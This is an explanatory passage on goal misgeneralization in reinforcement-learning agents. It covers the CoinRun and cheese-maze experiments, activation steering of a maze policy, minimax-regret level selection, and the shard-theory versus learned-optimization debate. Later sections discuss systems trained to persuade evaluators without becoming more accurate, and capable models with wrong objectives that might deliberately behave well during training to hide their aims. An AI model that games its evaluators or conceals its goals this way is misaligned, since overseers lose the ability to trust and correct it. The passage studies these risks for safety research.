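An agent that fails in a new setting may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be incompetent there. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues compared how well goal-seeking models and fixed programs with no goal explain the agent's path. They call the behavior goal misgeneralization if the agent's reward is low but the goal-seeking models explain its path better.

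They tested this definition in a small grid world. When an agent walked to where the goal had been during training, the method gave a probability of more than 99.9 percent that it was seeking a goal. For an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck after its starting point moved, the probability was about 7 percent. The method requires a list of possible goals and their prior probabilities, so it is hard to apply to large environments.

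The CoinRun agent's failure differs from one caused by a faulty reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. Those systems did well on the measure used to train them, whereas the CoinRun agent did badly on its own measure in the new levels, even though its reward was exactly what the designers wanted.

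Correcting the reward function therefore cannot prevent goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training environment does not distinguish between two goals, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The result does not predict which goal the agent will learn.

### Cheese, gems and keys

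Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. They rewarded an agent for reaching cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

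In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered the agent a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases. This is misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, because nothing in training indicated whether shape or color mattered.

The third task rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that pursuing keys was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

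### What a maze agent represents

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal activity of one of these agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese could appear anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze.

The agent did not always go to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers collected about 5,200 mazes in which the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner at what they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4 percent of the time. These were the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the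 cheese.

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although the mouse cannot walk through walls. Seeing cheese nearby therefore seems to make the mouse pursue it. This may be because a mouse that headed for the corner and turned toward any nearby cheese would have earned all the reward in training, so it never had to learn to cross a maze for cheese.

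A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. In 11 of them, the active cells marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in them with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese.

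The researchers could also steer the agent by setting one of the 32,768 values at that layer to a large positive number. The agent often went to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied activity from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the agent similarly ignored the position that the channels now indicated.

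The agent thus seems to represent the cheese in many locations where it doesn't pursue the cheese. The weight it gives the cheese depends on the cheese's location, whereas on Waterbirds the output layer gave the bird too little weight in every image.

The agent's pursuit of the cheese could also be partly separated from its pursuit of the corner. Mini and colleagues calculated how the agent's internal activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar change for the corner made the agent more likely to head there, and the researchers could apply both edits at once. But adding the cheese change or subtracting the corner change had little effect, so neither can simply turn a goal's strength up and down. Moving the cheese also steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels, so the network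 must contain other mechanisms for finding cheese.

### Predicting which objects an agent will pursue

If an agent's goals consist of learned attractions to particular features, they should be predictable from its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross, then trained some of them on a second object. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including shapes and a color that no agent had been trained to pursue.

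They gave each object a score for each agent, like the strengths of text features. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.7 percent of the pairs that weren't used to fit them. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although they had never had to choose between such objects during training.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than color. Color had more influence in the earlier maze with the yellow gem, so the preferred feature depends on more than the general type of network. The agents also kept their attractions from the first stage of training through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature.

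Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, set to 1 here. In a simplified version, if the object's current value is v, each of its features gains

(1 − v) × s²/(s_shape² + s_color²)

where s is how readily the agent learns that feature. Suppose s is 2 for shapes and 1 for colors:

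| Training | Value of cross shape | Value of blue | Value of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Red cross only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

After the first stage, a red cross already has a value of 0.8 because of its shape, so the second stage adds little. The final agent values blue five times as much as red, even though red was part of its most recent goal. Squared scale matters here, as it did in the two-number bird classifier. The gain also shrinks as the agent's performance improves, as in gradient starvation.

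The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages quite well. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents. All the agents used the same network design and training algorithm.

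### Choosing training levels by regret

A few levels with randomly placed coins prevented most of the failures in CoinRun, but designers may not know which levels they need. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods that look for useful levels automatically.

The methods rely on regret, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets:

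regret = best possible reward − agent's reward

Suppose reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner gets an average reward of about 1 − α. If α is 0.01, learning to find the cheese can raise the average by only 0.01, so a nearly optimal agent may still have the wrong goal. But its regret is close to 1 on the levels where the cheese is not in the corner.

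Minimax-regret training teaches the agent to minimize its regret on the levels where that regret is highest. One method samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a fixed-size store for training. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sampled levels have the cheese away from the corner, and the agent always goes to the corner. If the store holds 20 levels, those 10 make up half of it. Rare levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one therefore gain weight for as long as the agent fails on them, and nobody has to identify the wrong goal.

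Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal when it falls short of the optimum by at least α. But if minimax-regret training comes within ε of its own optimum, the agent's reward is within ε of the best possible under any mix of the available levels.

The experiments compared the methods on three tasks: one with the cheese usually in a corner, one with the cheese usually on a dish, and a version of the keys and chests. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels failed on the corner and keys tasks until about 10 percent of the levels were disambiguating. On the dish task, 1 percent was enough. On the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 percent, and some succeeded with less. When given exact values for the best possible reward, the most advanced method, which also edits stored levels to make similar ones, worked on all three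 tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001 percent.

Those exact values are usually unavailable, so a practical method can instead use the highest reward the agent has earned on a level. But if the agent has never done well on that level, the estimated regret is low and the method overlooks it. With such estimates, the most advanced method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, where the agent was unlikely to discover a good strategy by chance.

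The methods also cannot select levels they never encounter. When none of the training levels were disambiguating, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create levels that were. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels, which may be hard to guarantee outside a game.

### Many tendencies or one goal

The maze agent seemed to pursue different goals in different situations. Researchers disagree about whether more capable systems will do the same.

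Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which predicts that training produces behavior that depends on context. The forum page *Shard Theory* describes shards as computations that steer behavior and become active in particular contexts. When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens it and makes it more likely to activate in similar situations. A 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP with Pope contrasts "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

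*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) presents the opposing view that training may produce a system that searches for the actions that best serve an internal objective. Such a system could use the same search procedure in every situation, while heuristics would have to cover each situation separately.

They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where one bit halves the number of options. Suppose that training can supply P bits and that the environment has N situations, each of which needs a different policy. If a search procedure contributes x bits in every situation and costs training f(x) bits to build, each situation gets

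(P − f(x))/N + x

With invented values of 1,000 bits for P, 20 for x and 500 for f(x), the totals are:

| Situations | Heuristics only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 70 |
| 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |

Gradient descent favors search over heuristics when the environment is varied enough. The argument resembles the one from circuit efficiency, with situations in place of training examples. Hubinger and colleagues add that a bias toward simplicity favors search, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules.

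The agent's internal objective may still be wrong. If every door in training is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to seek red objects. Many objectives can fit the same training behavior, and some are probably simpler than the intended one. A wrong objective can also save computation, just as an animal that seeks food does not have to work out how each meal affects its chances of reproducing.

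Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to predicting what training will produce by counting the objectives that fit the training data. The same reasoning would predict that neural networks almost never generalize. In their example, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. Nearly all functions that fit those problems fail on new ones, yet the network generalized. Their objection is to arguments about scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers, but it applies equally to other wrong goals.

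The objection succeeds against simple counting, but the case for a compact wrong goal doesn't depend on counting. Running right and seeking the coin are both general rules, so we can't predict which one networks will learn just from knowing that they avoid memorizing. In many of the earlier experiments, shortcuts beat intended features because they were easier to learn. Belrose and Pope also call simplicity ambiguous, but Carlsmith's report, which they criticize, had already narrowed the term. *Simplicity arguments for scheming* focuses on the parameters a solution needs and warns against equating simplicity with "higher prior probability". That makes the claim clearer, but nobody has measured how many parameters different goals would require in a large model.

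The main objection to shard theory is that its best experimental evidence comes from small agents with narrow training. The maze agent could succeed with a few separate tendencies because the cheese was always near the corner. In a more varied environment, separate tendencies would earn less reward, so a general procedure would have a larger advantage.

Defenders can reply that gradient descent may not reach a solution just because it would have an advantage at the end of training. Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that much of a search procedure may have to be in place before it improves performance. Belrose and Pope argue that keeping a goal separate from the means of achieving it is also inefficient, since the system must store information that matters only for other goals. These obstacles are serious but may not be permanent. In the multiplication experiments, training produced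 a multistep algorithm once it rewarded the intermediate steps. Language models that write out their reasoning can also store intermediate results, which should make search easier if Hubinger and colleagues' argument is right.

In a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger acknowledges that researchers understand the biases of training poorly, and therefore considers separately a world in which the outcome depends heavily on the course of training and one in which it does not. Brown and Young's agents fall between the two, because early goals persisted but the order of training made only a modest difference overall.

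Consistent choices do not settle the dispute either. Brown and Young's agents had stable preferences between objects, but a sum of separate attractions to colors and shapes explained these preferences well. Each score also averages over many mazes, which would hide an effect of distance like the one in the cheese experiments.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) has a similar limitation. It divides AI errors into bias, a consistent tendency toward a particular wrong answer, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. In a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate as models grew, which is some evidence against the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But low variance would not show that an agent has a single goal, because an agent that always takes nearby cheese and always ignores distant cheese is also consistent in each maze.

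### Consequences for risk

A system made up of context-specific tendencies may be less likely to pursue one wrong goal across many situations. A months-long plan with many kinds of task would require the same aim to control behavior in all of them. Agents like the maze mouse, which changes direction depending on how close the cheese is, seem poorly suited to such a plan.

Such a system can still do harm in a single context, because its skills may work there even if it does not pursue the intended goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of language-model agents, notes that over a long task even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions. More varied training could also combine separate tendencies into a more general one that may not be what was intended.

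If an agent has learned context-specific tendencies, its good behavior in tests is also weaker evidence that it will behave well in new settings. Suppose an agent passes 300 randomly chosen tests. If it failed in 1 percent of such situations, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing them all, so its failure rate is probably below 1 percent. But this conclusion applies only to situations like those in the tests. The CoinRun agent could have passed thousands of levels with the coin at the right-hand end and still missed the coin when it was placed elsewhere.

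A single coherent goal would not necessarily make tests more reliable. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a capable system with the wrong objective might deliberately behave well during training. To do this, it would have to recognize that it was being trained or tested. A context-specific tendency, by contrast, can go undetected just because the test does not trigger it. The misalignment that disappeared in chat but persisted in agentic tasks could be such a tendency, and it shows why tests need to cover the settings where a model will be used.

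Checking an agent's individual steps may help, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* reports that the evidence for models that grade intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematical reasoning. Those results show that the models can catch errors visible within a step, but not that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. For example, each of the CoinRun agent's jumps could look correct even as it ran past the coin.
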